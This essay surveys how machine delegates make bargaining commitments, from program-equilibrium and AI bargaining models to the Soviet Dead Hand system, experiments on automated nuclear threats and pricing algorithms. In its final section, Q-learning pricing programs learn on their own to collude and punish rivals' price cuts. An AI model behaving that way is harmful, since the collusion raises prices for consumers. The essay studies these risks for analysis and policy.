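The contract can still work if the third party can't see the offer. A responder who asks for easier terms might then have received a generous offer and simply want to pay less, so the third party may refuse. This makes the threat to turn down a stingy offer believable again. Gerratana and Koçkesen give another game where this doesn't work, so the effect of hiding the offer from the third party depends on the details.

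The same logic applies to a machine with an override. Suppose Ana can pay the operator of her server to change her delegate's demand. If both delegates are fixed, she gets nothing by leaving hers alone and 40 by making it flexible, so she would pay any fee below 40. If Ben knows this, he can safely fix his own delegate and wait for her to pay. Ben has good reason to suspect an override, because Ana would benefit from having one he didn't know about.

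Her bargaining strength therefore depends on losing the ability to correct a mistake. An override that works only in emergencies might partly solve this, but Ben would then try to fake an emergency.

### Larger demands and unreliable commitments

Ana and Ben have so far had only one number to commit to. If they could choose any demand, 60 would be too modest.

Suppose fixing a delegate's demand costs 1. Instead of always demanding 60, Ana could demand the whole 100 one time in five and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible delegate, she still averages 60. Against a fixed one, she does at least as well because she usually gives way instead of clashing. She also pays the cost only a fifth as often. The same reasoning rules out every fixed demand between 50 and 100. Fixing a demand of 50 or less is pointless, since a flexible delegate does at least as well without the cost. Pei (2025),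 in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, traces this result to Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008).

Either one side then takes everything, or both randomise, in which case each commits 98% of the time and 96% of pairs clash. A principal has little reason to avoid a clash because conceding to a demand for 100 leaves it with nothing, whereas conceding to a demand for 60 left it with 40. If each side loses 100 in a clash, fewer pairs clash, but 11% still do.

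Unreliable commitments can make things worse. Suppose an attempt to bind a delegate works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it flexible. If Ben tries to commit to 100, Ana gets 5 on average by staying flexible and 9.5, minus the cost of the device, by trying to commit too. She also does better by trying if Ben stays flexible. The same is true for Ben, so both try, and 81% of pairs clash. With perfectly reliable devices, one side might have stayed flexible because it could gain nothing by committing too. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* credits Ellingsen and Miettinen with showing that uncertain success can make such mutual attempts unavoidable.

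In an earlier model, published in 1982, Crawford also found that weak commitments could be dangerous. As Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, each side in Crawford's model has private information about how much it would lose by backing down. Disagreement is possible, and if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of it. The intuition is that committing looks like a low-risk gamble when both sides will probably be able to back down, but occasionally neither can.

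In Ao and Wu's model, occasional failures did not necessarily undermine a commitment to cooperate. But a chance that the other side's commitment will fail encourages people to commit to taking everything.

Some models give more reason for hope. Pei studied what happens when the same two parties bargain repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next. A party who accepts an unfair division today can expect worse terms tomorrow, so refusing becomes worthwhile. If the parties are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria where both commit to half almost every time. However, a party who does obtain nearly everything can expect to keep it in these equilibria. Precedent can therefore preserve either a fair or an unfair division, even if each commitment lasts only one round.

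In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), how much a bargainer loses by conceding depends on what each side has demanded. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once. As the loss from conceding becomes extremely large, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution (distinct from Kalai–Smorodinsky), which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed proportion.

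The number of parties and the voting rule also matter. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal below some minimum. When everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of what the group could have had. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much. If the same holds for delegates, fixed delegates are a greater risk to states that must all consent to a treaty than to a committee that can outvote one member.

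### Programs that read each other

Ana might prefer a delegate that demands 60 from only some opponents. A *conditional commitment* is one whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. People can make these commitments, but programs are unusually suited to them because one program can read another's code.

Tennenholtz (2004) used this in *Program Equilibrium* to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma for players who meet only once. Each player submits a program to a computer. One possible program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate. A player who submits any other program is cheated and does worse, so neither has a reason to switch.

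Ana and Ben could agree on an equal split without either committing first or trusting the other. Each could submit the same program, which accepts an equal split if the other program is identical and demands 60 if it is not. They would then get 50 each. If Ben switched to another program, he would face a firm demand for 60 and could get at most 40.

Unfortunately, many other pairs of programs are just as stable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible result in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Ana and Ben can each force the other down to 40, so a 60–40 split is also stable. The programs could also each commit about 45% of the time and clash in a fifth of cases. This is stable too, because each side still averages 40 and would get no more by deviating.

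Tennenholtz's program also compares texts exactly. If Ana and Ben each wrote the equal-split rule in their own words, the texts would not match, and both programs would demand 60. To avoid this, Ana and Ben would have to negotiate the exact wording beforehand.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which bargaining fails even though conditional programs are available. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal has a favourite time, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both.

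One sensible program would hold out for its principal's favourite time but concede to an opponent that could never concede. It would get that time against programs that concede easily and avoid deadlock with those that can't. But if each principal expects the other to send this program, each does best to send one that never concedes, and the meeting doesn't take place. Both principals chose reasonably given what they believed, but each was wrong about which program the other would send.

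Their remedy is a *renegotiation program*, which contains an ordinary bargaining program and first works out what would happen if both sides used their ordinary programs. If the result would be wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. In the meeting example, both might propose the third time. Although a principal may worry that offering to renegotiate looks weak, the offer gives an opponent little to exploit, because an opponent that raises its demand in response no longer qualifies for the improvement.

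Under fairly mild assumptions about the principals' beliefs, each is at least as well off sending such a program. Under further assumptions, each can also expect at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome. That minimum is 40 if the largest possible demand is 60, and 0 if people can demand 100, though 0 is still much better than losing 100 in a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other's code exactly and that both principals take part. The first assumption would be hard to satisfy today with a large AI model, but easier with a short program that only signs or refuses.

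### Why DiGiovanni drops the assumption of equilibrium

Most of these results describe equilibria, where each side's choice is the best reply to what the other actually does. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining drops that requirement.

The model divides the interaction between two agents at a time *T*, the first moment each knows which program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs report their demands and what they will do if talks fail, then either agree or lock in incompatible demands. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on half and fight if refused.

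Agents make most of their strategic choices before *T*. An agent can make a partial commitment, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest for later. It can also hand the remaining decisions to a successor, open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other agent's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing better ways to commit. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents commit at the same moment, maximise expected utility or can read each other's code. However, all commitments are fully credible, and neither agent has private information, such as knowledge of its own strength.

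In the sequel, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why such capable agents would ever make incompatible demands, and works through the ways they might try to avoid it. Suppose Ana registers her program on a server where Ben can read it before choosing his own. She can add a clause that demands 60 if Ben looked first and 50 if he didn't. If Ben looks, he probably intends to adapt to her program, so he will probably accept 40. Ben can foresee this and may decide not to look, especially if he thinks he could get a good deal by committing without reading her program.

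Ben could add an escape clause that lowers his demand if the two programs clash, but Ana can respond the same way, by writing her program to ask for more whenever it detects such a clause.

Ana and Ben also can't rely on being equally rational to lead them to the same fair demand. Two agents can share a theory of good decisions and still disagree about how to model the situation or which evidence matters. DiGiovanni concludes that none of these methods is guaranteed to prevent collisions, but does not conclude that collisions are inevitable or that risking them is rational.

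Nash equilibrium would require Ana and Ben each to act as if they had correctly predicted the other's program, but each has a reason to avoid learning that program. DiGiovanni doubts that experience would teach agents to predict each other, because Ben's past choices reflected beliefs that he has since revised, and he probably made them when less was at stake. He also notes that people often depart from equilibrium even in simple games.

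This reply is convincing for a single confrontation with very high stakes. It is weaker for parties who make similar deals every day, such as two retailers who watch each other's prices, because they have plenty of experience and can recover from a few mistakes. Equilibrium models are therefore probably most accurate where the stakes are lowest.

Other researchers have looked for agreements that work without predicting how people will play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls predicting which of several equilibria people will choose an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem. It studies commitments that an observer can check by watching the game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), players jointly bind themselves to play a substitute game with the same structure, where every outcome is better for both than the matching outcome of the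 original. For example, Ana and Ben might agree that if their delegates clash, each will get nothing instead of losing 100.

That agreement could backfire, though, if they make it before choosing their delegates. Committing is less risky when a clash causes no loss, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits one time in five instead of one in 15. The average payoff falls from 49.3 to 48. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a form of moral hazard, like people driving carelessly because they have good insurance, and expects agents to join such agreements only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. To avoid this, Ana and Ben would have to keep choosing their delegates as if they would each still lose 100 in a clash.

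### What the models can and cannot tell us

The worked example shows that two principals can get into a damaging clash even if both are well informed and neither is malicious. It also shows which conditions matter, such as how much they can demand and what they can see. But its estimates of how often a clash will happen vary widely. The table shows the equilibrium where both sides randomise, when the device costs 1 and the demand is 100.

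| Demand | Payoff to each from a clash | How often each side commits | Share of pairs that clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 60 | −100 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 100 | −100 | 33% | 11% |

Knowing which row was right would not be enough to predict clashes, because the same game has other equilibria with none, and people may not play any of these equilibria. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, a laboratory experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), one player proposed a division and the other could commit beforehand to rejecting low offers. The responders used this power less aggressively than theory predicted. When both players could commit, some proposers did so even though it could not help them. These findings suggest that models overestimate how hard people will push, and that people may commit for reasons the models leave out.

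Theorists have adapted these games to pricing algorithms, which commit a company only until it next updates the algorithm, and to smart contracts. Those models have different rules, but they too assume that players already have a commitment device and know how to use it. To estimate how often principals delegate firm demands, and how often those demands conflict, researchers have to look at what people with access to such devices have done.

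## Automated retaliation in history and in survey experiments

The Soviet Union considered letting a machine launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, and its engineers got as far as designing the trigger. They designed it for Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, a system for ordering a retaliatory strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

Soviet strategy created the need for automated retaliation. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended absorbing a first strike and then retaliating with whatever survived (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). An American strike on Moscow could ruin that plan by killing the only people authorized to order retaliation.

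### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. Sending it probably required a conference call between the general secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. The command did not launch anything by itself, so they could send it while still unsure whether an attack was real.

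The same command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions held. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes officials turning the system on at this stage, during a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors then scanned for nuclear explosions.

If the sensors registered an attack, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff. According to an account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shut down if the link worked and there were no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, because officials were presumably alive and could order a counterattack themselves. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might have been a minister sent there for the crisis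 or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy.

The person in the bunker could then fire command missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a person. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave launch authority to lower-level commanders in various circumstances. But an officer with that authority might refuse to fire if the country had already been destroyed. A planner who wanted retaliation to be certain would have to remove the officer too, and Soviet engineers did design sensors that would launch the command missiles directly.

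### Did anyone build the automatic trigger?

Much of the evidence on Soviet automated retaliation comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with Soviet officers and engineers around the end of the Cold War, collected in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that a system was in place to launch all remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre was gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said the system was off and would be activated only during a crisis.

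Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it "was never realized". He said that his director and the party secretary for military industry had both approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev of the General Staff then rejected it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told the Americans that the machine existed.

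Other witnesses disagreed in the same way. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports, in its summary of the interviews, that General Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted the work. Several others said the automatic trigger was deployed, but only for use in crises.

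These accounts are old men's memories, and the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are based on notes. Soviet documents cited by Podvig suggest that officials discussed the automatic mode in the 1980s, that it lacked support among the leadership, and that the command system never operated in that mode. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. The documents are probably better evidence than the recollections, so most likely the system could never launch missiles in response to sensor readings without a person's involvement.

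The Soviet case is evidence against premise 1 of the early lock-in argument when the stakes are highest. The government feared a decapitating strike and had a workable design, yet it apparently declined to let a machine make the final decision. But this was only one government, and the reported objections were about danger and reliability, so it might have accepted a more dependable machine.

Keeping a person in the chain does not remove the risk of error, because an officer whose instruments show explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow has little other information to judge by. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside a false alarm from early warning systems and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia.

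### A threat that nobody announced

One version of Perimeter would have worked as a threat in Schelling's sense. According to Podvig, the idea discussed in the 1980s was to switch on the automatic mode during a period of danger and tell the adversary. Presumably an enemy who knew that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation would have less reason to try. The leadership did not adopt the plan to tell the adversary either, and the system stayed secret until the early 1990s. The Independent reported that Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, disclosed it.

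A retaliation system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked why the Soviets had kept theirs secret, and The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the answer. The Soviets were secretive in general, they worried that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to deter themselves.

The third reason came from two of Thompson's Soviet sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, whom WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes at greater length. A leader who believes that an incoming strike will destroy any chance to retaliate has to decide within minutes whether to launch, perhaps based on a false alarm. If retaliation is guaranteed, the leader can wait. Perimeter was supposed to calm the hotheads in Moscow, which required only that Moscow know about it.

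This account is flattering and comes from people who were close to the system, but it fits the rest of Soviet procedure, which favoured waiting for actual explosions before retaliating. It also describes a use of delegation that the argument for early lock-in leaves out, in which the machine's guarantee of retaliation would make its principal less hasty without requiring anything of the other side.

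Publicity might not have helped much anyway. Podvig notes that the United States was quite sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. An announcement about Perimeter would have been just as hard to check, since the Soviets could hardly have invited American inspectors into the bunker or demonstrated the system.

### The case for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed going further than the Soviets had. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes.

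Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and direct forces to carry out that response. They stressed that this would be far more than a dead man's switch like Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They compared this with three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept the deaths from that strike. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its rivals' borders, hoping that shared danger would bring everyone to arms control talks.

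Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to automated retaliation than their title suggests. They wrote that AI had failed many times, and that a system able to learn would be hard to build because it would have no practice games of nuclear war to learn from. They mainly wanted Washington to confront the shrinking time for decisions, whichever option it chose.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that decision time had not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle follows a less predictable path than an ordinary ballistic missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so a president would have more time to decide whether to take shelter or retaliate. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens coastal cities and ports, but cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off Washington are a real danger, but they already were during the Cold War.

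O'Brien's second objection would hold even if the warning time had collapsed. An adversary has good reason to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and to attack the sensors and communication links once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays Go, but such a program always has complete and accurate data about the board. A launch system that reacted whenever its data went missing would be terrifying, but one built to tolerate missing data might also miss the attack it was meant to detect.

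O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to guarantee retaliation: mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and submarines carrying a letter of last resort, which contains sealed instructions for the crew in case their government is destroyed. Like Perimeter, the letter delegates the decision to people who may have to act alone.

### False alarms, misplaced trust and hacking

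Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of why a person should stay in the chain. On the night of September 26, 1983, he was the officer on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite images showed no launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

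Podvig disputes a common version of the story, which Schwartz and Horowitz also give, in which Petrov kept the warning from superiors who might have ordered immediate retaliation. The alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions. Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger.

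Petrov doubted the computer's warning because a surprise attack was unlikely, a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the system was new and false alarms were familiar. None of these reasons came from the satellite data. The wider procedure was a second safeguard because it did not treat a warning as proof of an attack.

Other incidents had the same pattern. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show it to a visiting party official, and every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

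Operators were sceptical because they knew their equipment was bad. Better equipment could weaken this protection. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's conclusions too much and stop questioning them. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the worry that the next person in Petrov's position will believe the machine. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reached its conclusion, so they can't be certain that the conclusion is correct.

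A machine can also repeat its builders' mistakes while seeming objective. Soviet officials used a program named VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears. Its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

Hacking is another problem, even for systems disconnected from the internet. The Stuxnet attack reached an isolated Iranian nuclear facility. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. In a tense crisis, many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

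Hacking is worse than an ordinary fault for a principal who wants a credible threat. Ana's threat is no longer credible if her rival believes it can switch off her delegate. A third party who can trigger the delegate may also cause her to carry out a threat she never made.

### Three experiments on automated threats

No state has publicly delegated a nuclear threat to a machine to see whether an adversary would back down, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in surveys, using a crisis set in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

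In the first study, in September 2023, 800 UK citizens read a version in which the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Each then read one of two explicit threats that Russia would fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed the line. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Both groups also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group read that the automated system was on.

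Making the threat explicit had a large effect by itself. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%.

People put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was 20% with the computer and 10.9% with Putin. The higher perceived chance of a strike explained over a quarter of the computer's effect on support for backing down, so something else about the machine also mattered.

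Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the wording of this study made a difference between the automated and human-controlled threats easy to find. Participants read that a computer would make the final decision, whereas a real automated system might well have an override. In February 2024, the researchers ran a second study on about 1,060 people without the sentences about who would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible than the human-controlled one. The effect on their willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

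The third study, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 members of the UK Parliament. Because the sample was so small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both explicit threats, in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin in control | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
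| How far the threat deters the MP, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the human-controlled one, but the share who supported defying it was about 9 percentage points lower. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their credibility estimate because the technology was new and nobody could reason with the computer, so they preferred to avoid the worst case. Or MPs may have thought that the public would forgive them more easily for backing down from an unprecedented machine.

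The MPs' result is weaker than it looks, because the statistical tests covered only the possibility that automation made the threat more effective, not that it made the threat less effective. The difference on the 7-point scale had a p-value of about 0.04, which means that if automation had no effect, a gap at least that large in the predicted direction would turn up about 4% of the time. Counting gaps in both directions would roughly double the figure to 8%, above the usual 5% cut-off. The 9-point drop in support, with a p-value near 0.01, would still fall below the cut-off.

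### What the experiments can test

Members of the public read a randomly assigned threat, so the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the wording. Historical cases don't allow this inference, because a state that automated its arsenal would probably differ from other states in many ways. The experiments are the best available evidence that people facing a threat react to who, or what, controls it.

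The experiments show less about whether a state could convince people that its system was on. Each participant was told that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would have to work out whether Putin had kept a way to switch the system off, which is the problem of imperfect observation that Bagwell and later theorists studied. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that such doubts could weaken the threat, and leave their effect to later research. The experiments therefore test part of premise 1 but assume premise 3.

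Survey respondents also don't face the pressure of a real nuclear crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz included MPs because earlier research had found unusually large gaps between politicians and the public on nuclear questions, and they found one too. If politicians see little difference in credibility, a leader has less to gain from automation than the public's answers suggest. But Britain can retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, and people in a country without them might react differently.

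Leaders also have to consider how a threat could harm their own interests. In the first study, explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly increase these effects. It did raise the public's perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points, but the MPs saw no significant difference in that risk. A leader might avoid automation because of the risk of an accident, or welcome the extra fear it caused in the target.

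Leaders who care mainly about the present crisis could also find automation more attractive than their successors would. A threat can win a concession within days, while the target's extra military spending takes years to produce weapons.

In all three studies, only one side made a commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments could blunt nuclear threats by declaring beforehand that they will not give in, though they concede that this risks escalation. If Russia had already switched on its machine and Britain then made such a declaration, the two commitments would be incompatible. None of the participants faced this situation, which is the collision in premise 4.

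### Pledges to keep people in control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all made policy commitments by 2024 to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the subject at their last meeting that year. Schwartz and Horowitz propose going further through international agreements.

Russia, the state with a history of building such a system, is not on their list. Its published doctrine has moved towards faster reactions. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as allowing a launch before anything has exploded, but thinks it may be meant mainly to keep attackers uncertain. A person could still give the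 order under either version, so the doctrine doesn't establish whether retaliation would be automated.

A policy commitment is easier to reverse than a treaty or a law, and outsiders cannot easily inspect a nuclear command system to check whether its owner is keeping the promise. A government could break its pledge in secret to ensure retaliation. But to frighten its rivals with an automated launch system, it would have to tell them about the system, which would publicly break the pledge.

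## Pricing algorithms in models, simulations and markets

Companies have been much less cautious than governments about letting machines act alone. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner write in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon, and that by 2018 the average product there reportedly changed price every ten minutes. Clark and Ershov report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that firms selling pricing software to petrol stations say a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention.

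### A rule that outlasts the price

A pricing algorithm reads data such as costs, past sales and rivals' prices, and sets a price. Its owner might change the program a few times a year, while the price changes many times a day. Until the program changes, rivals have to respond to its pricing rule rather than to any particular price, so the rule is a temporary commitment.

Suppose Ana and Ben own the only two petrol stations in a town, and each can charge €1.80 or €1.70 a litre. The table shows their daily profits.

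| | Ben charges €1.80 | Ben charges €1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana charges €1.80 | €300 each | Ana €100, Ben €400 |
| Ana charges €1.70 | Ana €400, Ben €100 | €200 each |

On any single day, each earns more by charging €1.70, whatever the other does. If both do so, they earn €200 each, although they could have earned €300.

Now Ana installs a program that checks Ben's price every five minutes and copies it, and her contract fixes this rule for a month. If Ben cuts his price, he earns about 35 cents by taking some of her customers for five minutes. Then her price drops too, and he loses €100 a day. So he keeps his price at €1.80. Ana could have copied his prices by hand, but Ben might have doubted that she would do it overnight.

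If they set prices by hand, they could also both stay at €1.70 forever, because neither gains by being the only one to charge more. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) showed how temporary commitments can rule this out. Suppose both stations have programs that always charge €1.70. When Ben next gets to change his, he can switch to a matching program at no cost, since it will charge €1.70 for as long as Ana's does. When Ana's turn comes, she sees that Ben's program will match a higher price. She installs a matching program too, starts it at €1.80, and they both earn €300.

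In Lamba and Zhuk's model, chances to revise a program arrive at random, and a seller can easily work out the rival's program by trying a few prices and watching the response. Sellers base their choices only on the programs now in place. With two possible prices and standard assumptions about demand, both sellers end up charging the *monopoly price*, the one that maximises their joint profit. With more possible prices, both still earn more than they would under ordinary competition, and at least one gets close to half the monopoly profit or more, though the other may get less.

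This result is only partly reassuring about conflict, because when Lamba and Zhuk let sellers take past behaviour into account, they found many more equilibria, including some in which the conflict continued.

Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, had reached the stronger conclusion that short-run commitments to algorithms inevitably lead to collusion within certain parameter ranges. Lamba and Zhuk consider the limiting case behind this result unrealistic. The result also requires that each firm can decode its rival's algorithm while that algorithm is fixed. The same requirement appears as premise 3 of the argument for early lock-in, since Ana's matching rule restrains Ben only if he can tell that she has one.

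### When one firm is faster

Prices can also rise when only one firm has fast software and neither firm is trying to collude. Suppose two shops sell similar headphones that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 42 pairs a day, minus 2 for every euro of its own price and plus 1 for every euro of the other shop's. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges €14.

Suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other has software that reprices every hour to earn as much as possible given the slow shop's price. The software's most profitable price is €10.50 plus a quarter of the slow shop's price. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price, the software will cut too and win back some of the customers. This makes a cut less worthwhile, so the slow shop charges €15 and the software charges €14.25. The slow shop's daily profit rises from €392 to about €394, and the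 fast shop's rises to €406.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found such differences in speed among online retailers. In their model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, make rivals' prices differ and worsen the price effects of mergers in a competitive equilibrium. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) adds that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start this process.

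The headphone example also complicates premise 1, that principals gain by delegating firm demands. A fixed delegate did better than a flexible one when Ana and Ben divided 100, but here the shop that can't change its price gains less than the one that reacts. A firm that sets prices may therefore prefer a delegate that responds quickly over one that never gives way.

### How Q-learning programs learn to set prices

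Nobody has to write the matching rule. A program can work out its own by trial and error, and *Q-learning* is the method that economists have studied most. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program then repeats four steps:

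1. It finds the row for the current situation, such as the prices that both firms charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random to see what happens.
3. It records the profit and the new situation that results.
4. It moves the estimate for the price it charged a little towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of the best cell in the new row. It leaves every other cell alone.

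For example, suppose a cell holds 100, the program earns 6 by charging that price, and the best cell in the new row also holds 100. If the program counts future profit at 95% of its value, the new estimate is 6 + 95, or 101. If it gives the new estimate a weight of 15%, the cell rises to 100.15.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of these programs compete in a simulated market. Each program could choose from 15 prices and stored only the last pair of prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs first chose at random, then experimented less and less. They had no instructions to collude, no way to communicate and no prior information about the market.

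Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a *profit gain*, Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition, and a gain of 100% means they earn as much as a perfect cartel. In the petrol example, each station earns €200 under competition and €300 in a cartel, so average earnings of €285 would be a gain of 85%. The simulated gains ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the average gain was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

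High prices alone don't show collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled down, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, for instance to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Over the next five to seven periods, the two prices usually climbed back to their earlier levels. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it, typically by 3% or 4%.

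Punishment could not work in runs where the programs had no memory of past prices or put little weight on future profit. Prices in those runs stayed close to competitive levels, which is further evidence that the programs in the other runs had learned to punish.

The punishment was also short. Many theories of collusion rely on a *grim trigger*, where one price cut ends cooperation permanently, but Calvano and colleagues never saw one. They attribute this to the programs' random experiments, which would soon have trapped a program with a grim trigger in an accidental price war, so the programs had to learn to resume cooperating after a price cut. In 92% of sessions, the pair would return to its usual high prices from any combination of prices. This is nearly the opposite of two delegates getting stuck in a clash, and the programs learned it by making a very large number of small mistakes.

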